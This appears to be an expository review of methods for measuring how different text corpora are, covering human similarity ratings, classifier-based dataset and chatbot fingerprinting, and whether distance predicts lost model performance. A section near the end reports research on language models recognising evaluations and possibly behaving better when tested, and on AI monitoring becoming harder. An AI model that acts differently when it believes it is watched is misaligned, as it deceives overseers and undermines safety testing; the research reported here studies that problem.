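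Testing a model on the mixtures would not help much, because its accuracy on a mixture is the average of its accuracies on the two sources, weighted by their shares. The BERT model trained on film reviews would classify about 86% of an even mixture of film reviews and tweets correctly, halfway between its scores on the two. Because of this averaging, any measure that orders these mixtures correctly by their distance from film reviews also orders BERT's losses correctly. If Yelp reviews replaced the tweets, the correct order by distance would be the reverse of the order by loss, because BERT did better on Yelp reviews than on film reviews. A user needs to know whether accuracy will fall more on tweets or on product reviews, but mixing film reviews with each of them separately does not show which is farther from film reviews.

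Kilgarriff and Rose left it to future work to collect data on the real costs of adapting software. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* needed a separate experiment to connect its scores to a model's accuracy. The researchers generated seven sets of school mathematics problems by rewriting between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in an existing collection, and trained a small language model on each set. Diversity correlated almost perfectly with the model's accuracy on the original test problems (r = 0.97). Fidelity, which had passed its own mixture test, had no significant correlation with accuracy (r = −0.67, p = 0.10). However, there were only seven sets, all designed to have similar fidelity, so fidelity may still matter elsewhere.

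## Studies in which people rate how alike corpora are

Known mixtures cannot show whether tweets or product reviews are farther from film reviews, so one alternative is to ask people. Kour and colleagues note that researchers usually test measures of text similarity by how well they correlate with human judgements. Kilgarriff and Rose required any corpus measure to match "unequivocal human judgements". For example, it should score a corpus of syntax papers as more similar to a corpus of semantics papers than to a corpus of shopping lists. They called this requirement key but weak, because people have few direct intuitions about corpora.

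### Two raters and 561 pairs

Parsons, McCormac and Butavicius (2009), in *Human Dimensions of Corpora Comparison*, collected ratings for a much wider range of comparisons. They worked at an Australian defence research agency, and one of their aims was to make studies of classified and unclassified documents comparable. They chose 17 corpora in five categories: academic speech, news, other speech, email, and a remainder of abstracts and text messages. They drew two random samples of about 1,000 words from each corpus.

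Two research scientists from the agency compared all 561 pairs of the 34 samples. For each pair, they rated how similar the samples were in content (the subjects covered), structure (layout and arrangement), language use (wording, grammar and formality) and overall. They also rated how uniform the content of each sample was. The scale had seven points, and Parsons and colleagues reversed it for their analysis so that 1 means complete similarity and 7 means none. The figures below use the reversed scale.

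Each rater took about five hours, or 32 seconds per pair. Reading the 2,000 words in a pair takes about eight minutes at a normal speed, so the raters must have skimmed and relied on their memory of samples they had already seen.

The correlation between the two raters' overall ratings was 0.88. They gave identical ratings to half the pairs and came within one point of each other on 92%. If they had used each grade as often as they did, but at random, they would have come within one point on 56%. Both raters also recognised samples from the same corpus, giving these pairs an average of 1.59, compared with 5.20 and 5.55 for all other pairs.

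Agreement was much lower on some narrower comparisons, as the correlations between the two raters show:

| Rated similarity | Pairs from the same category | Pairs from different categories | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Structure | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Language use | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Overall | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The correlation across all pairs is higher than within either group because both raters judged samples from the same category to be more alike. Given their average ratings, this alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.57.

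The two lowest figures are for structure within a category and content across categories. This is probably because people can easily see that a newspaper and a text message have different layouts, but find it harder to say how much the layouts of two newspapers differ or how far apart two unrelated subjects are.

The raters weighed the three aspects differently too. Parsons and colleagues used a regression to predict each rater's overall ratings from the ratings of content, structure and language use, and it accounted for 97% of the variation for both raters. Language use had the largest weight for rater A (0.48, against 0.40 for structure), while structure had the largest for rater B (0.51, against 0.36 for language use). Content had a weight of about 0.16 for both. If text messages differed from a newspaper only in language use, and a set of tables differed from it by the same amount but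 only in structure, rater A would rate the text messages as farther from the newspaper and rater B would rate the tables as farther.

### Most pairs got one of two grades

The raters used the scale very unevenly. The table shows how many pairs they gave each overall rating.

| Overall rating | 1 (most alike) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (least alike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 17 | 46 | 65 | 35 | 73 | 230 | 95 |
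| Rater B | 18 | 25 | 34 | 67 | 22 | 268 | 127 |

Rater A put 58% of the pairs in the two most dissimilar grades, and rater B put 70%. All but one of these pairs came from two different categories. A rater who judged an email and a newspaper to be very different had little room left on the scale to record how different. Both raters gave 319 of the pairs a 6 or 7, but they often disagreed about which, and their ratings of those pairs correlated at only about 0.33.

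A researcher who wants to know which of two new kinds of text is farther from a model's training data needs these finer distinctions. Rater B gave nearly half of all pairs a 6, so many such comparisons would end in a tie. Parsons and colleagues chose a seven-point scale because earlier research had found that number to be best. People who cannot reliably separate a 6 from a 7 would probably not use the extra points on a longer scale consistently.

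### How well the ratings match chi-square

Parsons and colleagues also calculated Kilgarriff's chi-square score for every pair. They tried samples of about 1,000 and 10,000 words, lists of 50 to 700 common words, and versions with and without words such as "the" and "but". They chose the larger samples and the longest list, with all words included, because this combination matched the ratings best, so the correlations below are probably a little too high.

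Chi-square correlated with the overall ratings at 0.68 for rater A and 0.64 for rater B. Within a category, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.49. The raters agreed with each other much more than either agreed with chi-square, so they must have responded to something that word counts do not capture. One possibility is layout, which the raters could see but word counts do not record.

The result could also depend heavily on the rater. For the 28 pairs of newspaper samples, chi-square correlated at 0.65 with rater A's overall ratings and at 0.18 with rater B's, though with so few pairs, chance may explain part of the gap. A study using only one of these raters would have found that chi-square worked either well or hardly at all for newspapers.

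The crowded grades also make it hard to evaluate chi-square. When Parsons and colleagues divided the range of chi-square scores into seven equal bands, the 230 pairs that rater A had graded 6 fell into five of them. This spread may reflect real differences that rater A had no grades left to record, or differences that do not matter to a reader. The ratings cannot show which, because they were the standard for judging chi-square.

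### Too much to read and too many pairs

The raters saw only about 2,000 words from each corpus. Kilgarriff and Rose point out that people do not read large corpora the way they read coherent texts, so they can rarely form intuitions about them. One person would need about 800 hours to read a corpus of 50,000 film reviews averaging 234 words each.

A sample is quicker to read but may not represent the corpus. When the raters compared two samples of the same academic corpus, their average rating for content was 4.88, towards the dissimilar end of the scale. In one corpus of panel discussions, for example, one sample came from the humanities and arts and the other from the biological and health sciences. Changes in proportions are also hard to detect in small samples. If complaints rise from 10% to 20% of a site's reviews, someone who reads ten reviews will see one more complaint on average,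 which could easily be chance.

Kour and colleagues similarly object that people may be able to judge the similarity of two sentences but cannot consistently compare two large sets of them. They add that ratings are expensive and subjective, and that superficial features such as length can influence judgements that should concern only meaning.

The number of comparisons is also an obstacle. Comparing every pair of n corpora takes n(n − 1)/2 ratings, so ten times as many corpora need about 100 times as many ratings. At the pace of the two raters, 100 corpora with one sample each would take 44 hours, and 1,000 would take about 4,450 hours. A true metric obeys the triangle inequality, which would let one skip some comparisons, but this doesn't work with ratings that break it.

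Splitting the pairs among many people would leave each person with fewer to rate, but people who weigh aspects of similarity differently would then judge different pairs. Having everyone rate every pair and averaging the results would avoid this, but the average might match nobody's judgement. Parsons and colleagues cited earlier evidence of this problem, which is one reason they used two raters and analysed each rater's judgements separately.

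### Similar in what respect?

Even a rater with unlimited time would have to decide what to compare, because corpora can be alike in one respect and unlike in another. Kilgarriff and Rose therefore called asking someone for a single similarity score "an exercise of dubious value".

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general objection in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), which Medin, Goldstone and Gentner explain in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, so calling them similar means little until one says in what respect. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, a listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are avid chess players, and the remark about chess then supplies all the meaning. Goodman concluded that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled".

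Medin and colleagues took this objection seriously but did not give up on similarity. They noted that people agree fairly well when they rate it, and argued that a judgement based on several properties is useful because it lets people guess that two things share other properties. In their view, comparing two things helps determine which respects matter.

If so, the respects can change from one comparison to the next and with the rater's knowledge. In one study that Medin and colleagues describe, beginners grouped physics problems by their surface features, while experts grouped them by the underlying principles. A doctor and a linguist might similarly disagree about whether two collections of medical notes are alike.

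One remedy is to ask raters how alike the texts are in a specific respect, as Parsons and colleagues did for content, structure and language use. But two of these narrower ratings produced the lowest correlations in their study. Their definition of structure covered layout, length, page breaks and the relationships between parts of a document, so each rater still had to decide how much each mattered. A much narrower question, such as which corpus has longer sentences, would get more consistent answers, but a computer could answer it without a rater.

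Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, found the same difficulty among people who compare sets of machine-written texts. They interviewed 13 researchers who used language models for open-ended tasks. The interviewees often talked about the similarity, diversity or distribution of a model's outputs, but had no shared definitions of these terms for text. One, who had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet, said that the plots might all differ but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and asked, "Is that similar?" Some interviewees needed only a handful of outputs to form an impression, while others needed hundreds. Many found a long list of outputs overwhelming.

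Reif and colleagues also gave crowd workers questions with known answers. One test asked which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, and the correct answer was the set generated with more randomness. People were 12 percentage points more accurate when they saw the outputs merged into a graph than in a plain list. Another test asked them to find specific differences between the outputs of two prompts, and they were 10 points more accurate with the list. People can therefore answer some precise questions about sets of texts, but their accuracy depends on how the texts are displayed.

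### Ratings and the conditions for a metric

Suppose that raters agreed on what to compare and had time to do it. Their ratings might still not behave like distances. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether similarity judgements meet the conditions for a metric and proposed that people compare lists of features instead. In this model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

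A ∩ B is the set of features that a and b share, A − B the set that only a has, and B − A the set that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky expected people to focus on a, the subject of the sentence "a is like b", which makes α larger than β.

Similarity can then depend on the direction of comparison. Suppose a small corpus of legal letters and a large general corpus share five features, and the letters have one feature of their own while the general corpus has ten. If f counts features and the weights are θ = 1, α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the similarity of the letters to the general corpus is 5 − 0.4 − 1 = 3.6, while the similarity of the general corpus to the letters is 5 − 4 − 0.1 = 0.9.

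Tversky tested this prediction on 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of all 21 pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were significantly higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

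The effect also appeared in a task without ratings. Thirty-two people saw two block letters in quick succession, one of which they knew in advance, and said whether the two were the same. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the known letter contained the other, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the known one.

Later evidence suggests that the effect of order on ratings is weak. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, found no asymmetry in two experiments with 84 and 261 students. In a third experiment, each person rated a pair in one direction and then immediately in the other. The average ratings were 4.22 and 3.97 on a nine-point scale, a small difference in the direction Tversky had predicted. Tversky had accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings. The raters in the corpus study judged each pair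 in only one order, so their ratings cannot show whether order mattered.

Asymmetric ratings could not form a metric, but they could still be useful. A model trained on a general corpus may do well on legal letters, while one trained only on legal letters may do badly on general text. A measure meant to predict lost accuracy may therefore need to depend on which corpus the model was trained on.

Another problem is that people's ratings of difference are not always the reverse of their ratings of similarity. Aguilar and Medin describe an experiment in which Tversky found that people judged East and West Germany to be both more similar to each other and more different from each other than Sri Lanka and Nepal. No single distance can represent both judgements, because it would have to be both smaller and larger for the Germanies than for the other pair. The judgements conflicted because people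 knew more about the two Germanies, and gave more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference. When Aguilar and Medin asked people to list features, 32% of those listed for similarity were shared, compared with 19% for difference. However, the average similarity and difference ratings in their study were nearly the reverse of each other, so the wording may matter only for some pairs.

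Tversky cast doubt on the triangle inequality by pointing out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. The same can happen with corpora. Tweets about films resemble film reviews in subject and tweets about football in style, but film reviews and tweets about football have little in common.

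Tversky acknowledged that such examples do not strictly refute the triangle inequality, because ratings have no true zero and a constant can therefore be added to all of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, distances of 1, 1 and 7 violate the inequality. Adding 5 to each gives 6, 6 and 12, which just satisfies it, and adding 5 works for any set of ratings on that scale. Parsons and colleagues added a constant for this purpose when they turned their ratings into maps of the corpora. Their adjusted ratings satisfy the inequality because of the constant, so they are not evidence that the raters' judgements do.

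Finally, a distance between two corpora should not depend on which other corpora are in the study, but similarity judgements sometimes depend on the alternatives. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. People probably compared political systems when Poland was an option and geography when Norway was.

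This effect may be much smaller in general. The *Features of similarity* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Evers and Lakens (2014), with a mixed outcome. They found an average effect of 4.75% but no sign of a remaining effect of the kind Tversky had proposed (0.41%).

### Where human judgements are more reliable

People agree about large differences, and a measure should reflect that. Both raters in the corpus study put samples of the same corpus close together and most samples from different categories far apart. There would be good reason to distrust a measure that put one sample of a newspaper closer to text messages than to another sample of the same newspaper, even if it ordered mixtures well.

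Human judgements have also supported MAUVE, one of the embedding-based measures. Pillutla and colleagues tested it on text from eight versions of GPT-2 (four model sizes, each with two ways of choosing the next word). They showed 214 crowd workers the beginning of a text and two continuations from different sources, either two GPT-2 versions or one version and a human writer. The workers chose which continuation was more human-like, which was more interesting and which was more sensible. Each pair of sources got 90 ratings.

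Pillutla and colleagues turned these choices into a score w for each source, using the Bradley-Terry model:

log(odds of preferring source i to source j) = wᵢ − wⱼ

They then compared the order of the eight versions with the order MAUVE gave. The rank correlation was 0.95 for how human-like the text was, 0.81 for how interesting it was and 0.86 for how sensible it was. With eight items, a correlation of 0.95 means that the two orders differ by two swaps of neighbouring versions. For perplexity, a common alternative, the correlations were 0.81, 0.64 and 0.74 respectively.

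This is good evidence that MAUVE can stand in for human ratings of these models' text, but the workers compared the quality of individual texts, not how alike two corpora were. Their judgements can substitute for distance only because one of the two corpora is human writing, so an unnatural text is probably unlike it. Asking the same question would not help to compare tweets with product reviews, since people wrote both.

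The Bradley-Terry scores also place every source on a single line, so the distances between sources satisfy the triangle inequality whatever the raters' judgements were. Two sources with the same score could differ completely in subject and style.

Ratings of individual texts can also miss a lack of variety. When Reif and colleagues repeatedly asked a language model for the biography of an invented historical figure, most of the figures were named Elara. A rater who read only one of these biographies would have no reason to lower its score.

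## Differences that classifiers detect and readers miss

A neural network can easily separate some corpora that people can barely tell apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied seven large datasets for training language models. All seven consist of web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and their makers extracted, filtered and deduplicated the pages in similar ways.

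Two machine-learning researchers looked at several texts from each of two of these datasets, C4 and FineWeb. They then sorted 100 unlabelled texts, half from each, and got 63% right on average. A classifier with 160 million parameters, which is small for a language model, got 88% right. The proxy A-distance between C4 and FineWeb therefore depends on the domain classifier used to calculate it, and is 0.52 with the readers and 1.52 with the network.

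The readers were at a disadvantage because the network trained on 160 million tokens from each dataset, which would take a person about 16,000 hours to read. More practice might have helped the readers, and with so few test texts, their average could be off by seven points in either direction by chance. But people who judge corpora by reading samples never have 16,000 hours, so the comparison fairly reflects how they work.

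The network also did well on the other datasets. Its accuracy on the 21 possible pairs ranged from 69.4% for C4 and DolmaCC to 99.2% for FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline. It assigned 74.8% of texts correctly when choosing among C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, and 60.7% when choosing among five datasets, where random guessing would get 20% right.

### What the network relied on

To find out what gave the datasets away, Mansour and Heckel altered the C4 and FineWeb texts and retrained the network on each altered version. In some versions, a language model rewrote every text. In another, a program removed line breaks, list markers and extra spaces. They also trained a simpler classifier that used only word counts. The table adds the proxy A-distance for each accuracy. (For the original texts, they give 88% in the comparison with readers and 87.4% elsewhere.)

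| Classifier and texts | Accuracy | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, original texts | 63% | 0.52 |
| Word counts, original texts | 63.5% | 0.54 |
| Network, rewritten with little formatting | 66.0% | 0.64 |
| Network, formatting removed | 72.4% | 0.90 |
| Network, rewritten freely | 79.5% | 1.18 |
| Network, rewritten sentence by sentence | 83.2% | 1.33 |
| Network, original texts | 87.4% | 1.49 |

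Rewriting the text sentence by sentence lowered the network's score by only four points, so exact wording mattered little. Formatting mattered more, but the network still did much better than guessing when formatting was removed. The datasets also differ somewhat in vocabulary and subject matter, and Mansour and Heckel conclude that no single feature explains the result.

The readers did about as well as the word counts. They could see the formatting, but apparently didn't know which details to look for. Some are easy to see once someone points them out. For example, the tool that extracted the text for DCLM-Baseline very often put a blank line between sentences.

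### How the classifier and the texts change the distance

A stronger classifier found a larger difference between the same datasets. With 80 million training tokens per dataset, the small network reached 73% accuracy on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, while a classifier built from a model with eight billion parameters reached 82%. When Mansour and Heckel froze the small network after its general language training and trained only a linear classifier on top, accuracy fell to 33.2%, no better than guessing among three datasets. A researcher who used that frozen network as an encoder, with a linear domain classifier, would have concluded that the three datasets were identical.

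A classifier's accuracy also depends on how much text it receives per decision. When Mansour and Heckel joined texts from the same dataset into passages of 2,048 tokens, accuracy on the same three datasets rose from 74.8% to 95.2%. Two proxy A-distances are therefore comparable only if the classifiers received similar amounts of text per decision.

Classifiers that label one text at a time are poor at detecting a change in proportions, which Mansour and Heckel call a fundamental limitation. Suppose complaints make up 10% of one review corpus and 50% of another, and the corpora are otherwise alike. The best classifier assigns every complaint to the second corpus and every other review to the first. It correctly classifies 90% of the first corpus and 50% of the second, so its accuracy is 70% and the proxy A-distance is only 0.8. A person who counted the complaints in a modest sample of each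 corpus would easily notice the difference.

### Fingerprints in text from trained models

The differences between training datasets carry over to the text that models produce. Mansour and Heckel took three published models, each trained on a different one of the seven datasets, and generated 8,192 texts from each model, starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.2% of the generated texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.8% of real texts from those datasets.

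A classifier that told RefinedWeb from DCLM-Baseline with 99.0% accuracy scored 97.4% on text from models trained on each dataset. After those models were also trained to follow instructions, it scored 89.1% on their text, so the further training weakened the differences but did not remove them.

Developers often keep their training data secret, so this method could help outsiders estimate what a model learned from. Mansour and Heckel tried it on a model trained on known proportions of books, computer code, Wikipedia and web pages. The classifier assigned the model's generated text to these sources in close to the true proportions. When they added three sources that the model had not trained on, the classifier assigned almost nothing to two of them. It assigned some web text to the third, C4, which consists of pages from Common Crawl.

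### Identifying which model wrote a text

Finished chatbots are even easier to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chatbots from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 others. The classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time.

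Sun and colleagues also retrained the classifier on altered answers, for which guessing would give 20% accuracy. Accuracy was 88.9% when they shuffled the words, so word choice alone identifies most answers. But the exact words cannot be the only clue, because accuracy was 91.4% when another model paraphrased the answers and 91.8% when that model translated them into Chinese. Accuracy fell to 58.1% on summaries of the answers, and was 73.1% when they removed everything except formatting marks such as headings and bullet points.

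As a baseline, Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish answers that one model had produced using different methods of choosing the next word. The best accuracy for any pair of methods was 59.6%. The classifier separated every pair of chatbots with an accuracy of 97.2% to 99.9%, which corresponds to proxy A-distances of 1.89 to 2.00. These distances are so close to the maximum that they are little help in judging which chatbots are most alike.

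The results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 show how unstable such a distance can be:

| Study | Classifier | Source of prompts | Accuracy | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansour and Heckel | small network | OpenHermes | 51.3% | 0.05 |
| Mansour and Heckel | large language model | OpenHermes | 70% | 0.80 |
| Sun and colleagues | large language model | UltraChat | 97.2% | 1.89 |

All three classifiers trained on about 10,000 answers from each chatbot. Mansour and Heckel found that DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o were easier to tell apart on prompts from UltraChat than on prompts from OpenHermes, both of which are public collections. They suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its model on GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes prompts. To test whether such training could make two models harder to tell apart, they trained another model, Qwen, on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. A classifier's accuracy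 at distinguishing Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%.

In this case, ordinary inspection gave a similar hint. When someone asked DeepSeek-V3 which model it was, it answered that it was ChatGPT.

Training on another model's output can also pass on that model's characteristics. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on answers from Meta's Llama and another on answers from Google's Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

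### Datasets that only look matched

Some studies depend on two datasets being alike, which a classifier can check better than a reader can. Dataset inference, for example, tests whether a model was trained on a particular dataset by comparing the model's scores for the suspect texts with its scores for similar texts that were definitely not in its training data. If the suspect texts score more like training data, researchers conclude that the model was trained on them. Membership inference is the equivalent test for a single text.

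Both methods can give wrong results if the two sets of texts differ for some other reason. Zhao and colleagues applied dataset inference to the random sets of one blogger's posts that their neural network could barely tell apart. The model had trained on neither set, but in all five trials the test falsely indicated that it had trained on one of them, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A reader would almost certainly have seen no difference between the sets. The test pools many texts, so even a tiny average difference becomes statistically significant, as it did in Kilgarriff's chi-square tests on large corpora.

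If a classifier that never sees the model under test can separate the supposed training texts from the unseen ones, a successful membership test may only have detected a difference between the two sets of texts. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which most membership tests did only slightly better than guessing once the benchmarks were free of such differences.

Their own solution starts by cutting the suspect documents into short passages and having a language model write a new ending for each. Their neural network could barely distinguish the real endings from the generated ones (its AUC was 52.2%, and guessing gives 50%). To account for the remaining difference, they train two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's scores for the text. The result counts as evidence that the suspect model trained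 on the real texts only if adding the scores improves the classification.

Adding the scores raised the AUC from 53.8% to 55.6% for blog posts that the model had trained on, but only to 53.9% for posts it had not seen. The method also gave the right answer for 16 parts of the Pile, a large public training dataset, both for texts the model had trained on and for texts it had not.

### Tests and real use

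Safety researchers face a similar problem when they test language models. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave better during the test, which would make the result misleading. Here the two corpora are transcripts of tests and transcripts of real conversations, and the model being tested acts as the classifier.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

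The models were not trained specifically for this task, so they were more like the two readers of C4 and FineWeb than like the network. As with human raters, the wording of the question affected the answers. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of the best ones for each, lowered the AUC by up to 0.08.

Part of the models' success probably came from differences that have nothing to do with testing. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest were longer tasks such as coding. A rule that called every chat a test and everything else real would therefore have an AUC of 0.60.

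Models' apparent ability to recognise tests also depended partly on the writing style of the model in the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts from each of the six, and all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Which model had produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have accounted for none. The effect remained after they replaced up to nine of the last messages with text from another model.

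Readers of a model's output may also miss a difference that is present in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear classifiers could distinguish tests from real use based on the internal activity of models of various sizes and designs. But when a judge checked the output of six models for signs of evaluation awareness, it found none in more than 93.9% of the samples.

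Differences that readers miss are a problem for oversight that relies on reading. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. It reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

For this purpose, Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to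 discount the safety results.

### Why a detectable difference may not matter

The blank lines in DCLM-Baseline are a real example of a trivial mark, like the tag "posted from the app", that makes a dataset easy to recognise. They do so whether or not they affect a model that processes the text.

A classifier can also tell apart the texts of models that differ little in ability. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the models' starting weights and the order of the training texts. A classifier identified which of the three had written a text 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Even when only the starting weights differed, its accuracy was 39.9%. The models' scores on standard tests were nearly identical.

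Mansour and Heckel checked this more directly by training a small language model on each of the seven web datasets and measuring its perplexity on all seven. Perplexity also depends on how predictable the target text is, but this doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same target. The table shows the results for RedPajama-V2, on which a model trained on the same dataset had a perplexity of 26.7.

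| Training data | Accuracy at telling it from RedPajama-V2 | Perplexity on RedPajama-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 77.7% | 35.7 |
| FineWeb | 80.5% | 29.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 80.7% | 28.9 |
| DolmaCC | 90.9% | 34.9 |
| C4 | 95.6% | 34.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 99.1% | 33.1 |

FineWeb-Edu was the hardest dataset to tell from RedPajama-V2, but the model trained on it had the worst perplexity. This may be because FineWeb-Edu consists mostly of educational pages, so the model saw little of the rest of the web. DCLM-Baseline was the easiest to tell apart, but models trained on three of the other five datasets did worse on this target.

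The detectable differences between the datasets did matter to language models, however. On each of the seven datasets, the model trained on that dataset had the lowest perplexity, and a model trained on an equal mixture of all seven had the second lowest. The mixture also gave the lowest perplexity on two separate benchmarks. Mansour and Heckel take this as evidence that the datasets contain features of their own and that mixing them helps a model generalise. But how much worse a model will do on another dataset cannot be predicted from a classifier's accuracy alone, partly because it depends on which of the two datasets the model was trained on. The classifier told FineWeb-Edu from DCLM-Baseline with 98.5% accuracy. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity on DCLM-Baseline 77% higher than a model trained on DCLM-Baseline itself. In the opposite direction, the increase was only 22%.

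## Benchmark studies of whether distance predicts lost performance

Most users care less about a model's perplexity than about its score on a task, such as classifying reviews. To test whether distance predicts lost performance, researchers therefore collect several labelled datasets for one task. They train a model on one dataset, the source, and measure how much lower it scores on another, the target, than on unseen source texts. They repeat this for every pair of source and target, then correlate these performance drops with the distances between the datasets. Five datasets give 20 pairs, because each can be the source for four targets.

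### Twelve measures on three tasks

Kashyap and colleagues made the broadest early comparison, covering 12 distance measures and 130 combinations of source and target. They trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to tag words by part of speech, recognise named entities such as people and organisations, and classify sentiment. They used eight datasets for each of the first two tasks and five for sentiment. The table shows how eight of the measures correlated with the performance drop.

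| Measure | Tagging | Entity recognition | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| Wasserstein | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| CORAL | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
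| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

A different distance measure best predicted the performance drop on each task. If the correlations are linear, the best measure accounted for about a quarter of the variation in drops for tagging and entity recognition, and about half for sentiment. In theory, one reason to expect weak correlations is that a large distance allows a large drop but doesn't require one.

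Jensen-Shannon divergence was not the best measure on any task, but it was within 0.07 of the best on all of them, which made it a safer choice than most for a new task. Cosine distance was popular at the time but almost useless for tagging and sentiment. Maximum mean discrepancy depended heavily on the kernel. Of the four kernels, the Gaussian was the best for tagging and the worst for entity recognition.

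Kashyap and colleagues also tested the usual assumption in this kind of study that each dataset is a separate domain. They used silhouette scores, which are positive when texts lie closer to their own dataset than to any other, near zero when datasets overlap, and negative when texts lie closer to another dataset. Most scores were slightly negative, and none was above about 0.02. They concluded that the datasets were not distinct domains and warned that other differences between them, such as label frequencies, could therefore affect the correlations.

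### Harder targets and lost performance

A model can lose accuracy on a new dataset just because that dataset is harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) separates this effect from the effect of training on the wrong data by measuring two drops. The source drop is how far a model's score on the target domain falls below its score on the source domain it was trained on, and the target drop is how far that same target score falls below the score of a model trained on the target domain.

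Suppose a model trained on film reviews classifies 90% of film reviews and 75% of tweets correctly. A model trained on tweets also classifies 75% of tweets correctly.

- The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15 points.
- The target drop is 75 − 75 = 0 points.

Training on tweets would have gained nothing, so the model's 15-point loss is due to tweets being harder to classify. In general,

source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty

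where the difference in difficulty is the source-trained model's score on the source minus the target-trained model's score on the target. An easy target can also hide a problem. If a model scores 75% on its source and 80% on a target where a target-trained model would score 90%, the source drop is −5 and the target drop is 10. Someone who looked only at the source drop would think that the model had transferred perfectly.

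Calderon and colleagues measured source and target drops on seven tasks, with 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts. They calculated Jensen-Shannon divergence from word frequencies, as Kashyap and colleagues had done. The table gives the average rank correlations for models fine-tuned on the source, meaning pretrained models adapted to the task by further training on the source. The last column gives the average drop, which is the same for both kinds of drop when every dataset serves as both source and target.

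| Task | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | Difficulty and source drop | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 3.45 |
| Opinions on particular features of a product or service | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 22.99 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 2.72 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
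| Writing questions | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Summarising | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Writing titles | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1.24 |

On five of the seven tasks, the divergence had almost no correlation with the source drop, but the difference in difficulty correlated strongly with it. Part of the second correlation arises because both quantities include the model's score on the source. But the correlation could not have been so high if the datasets had been equally hard.

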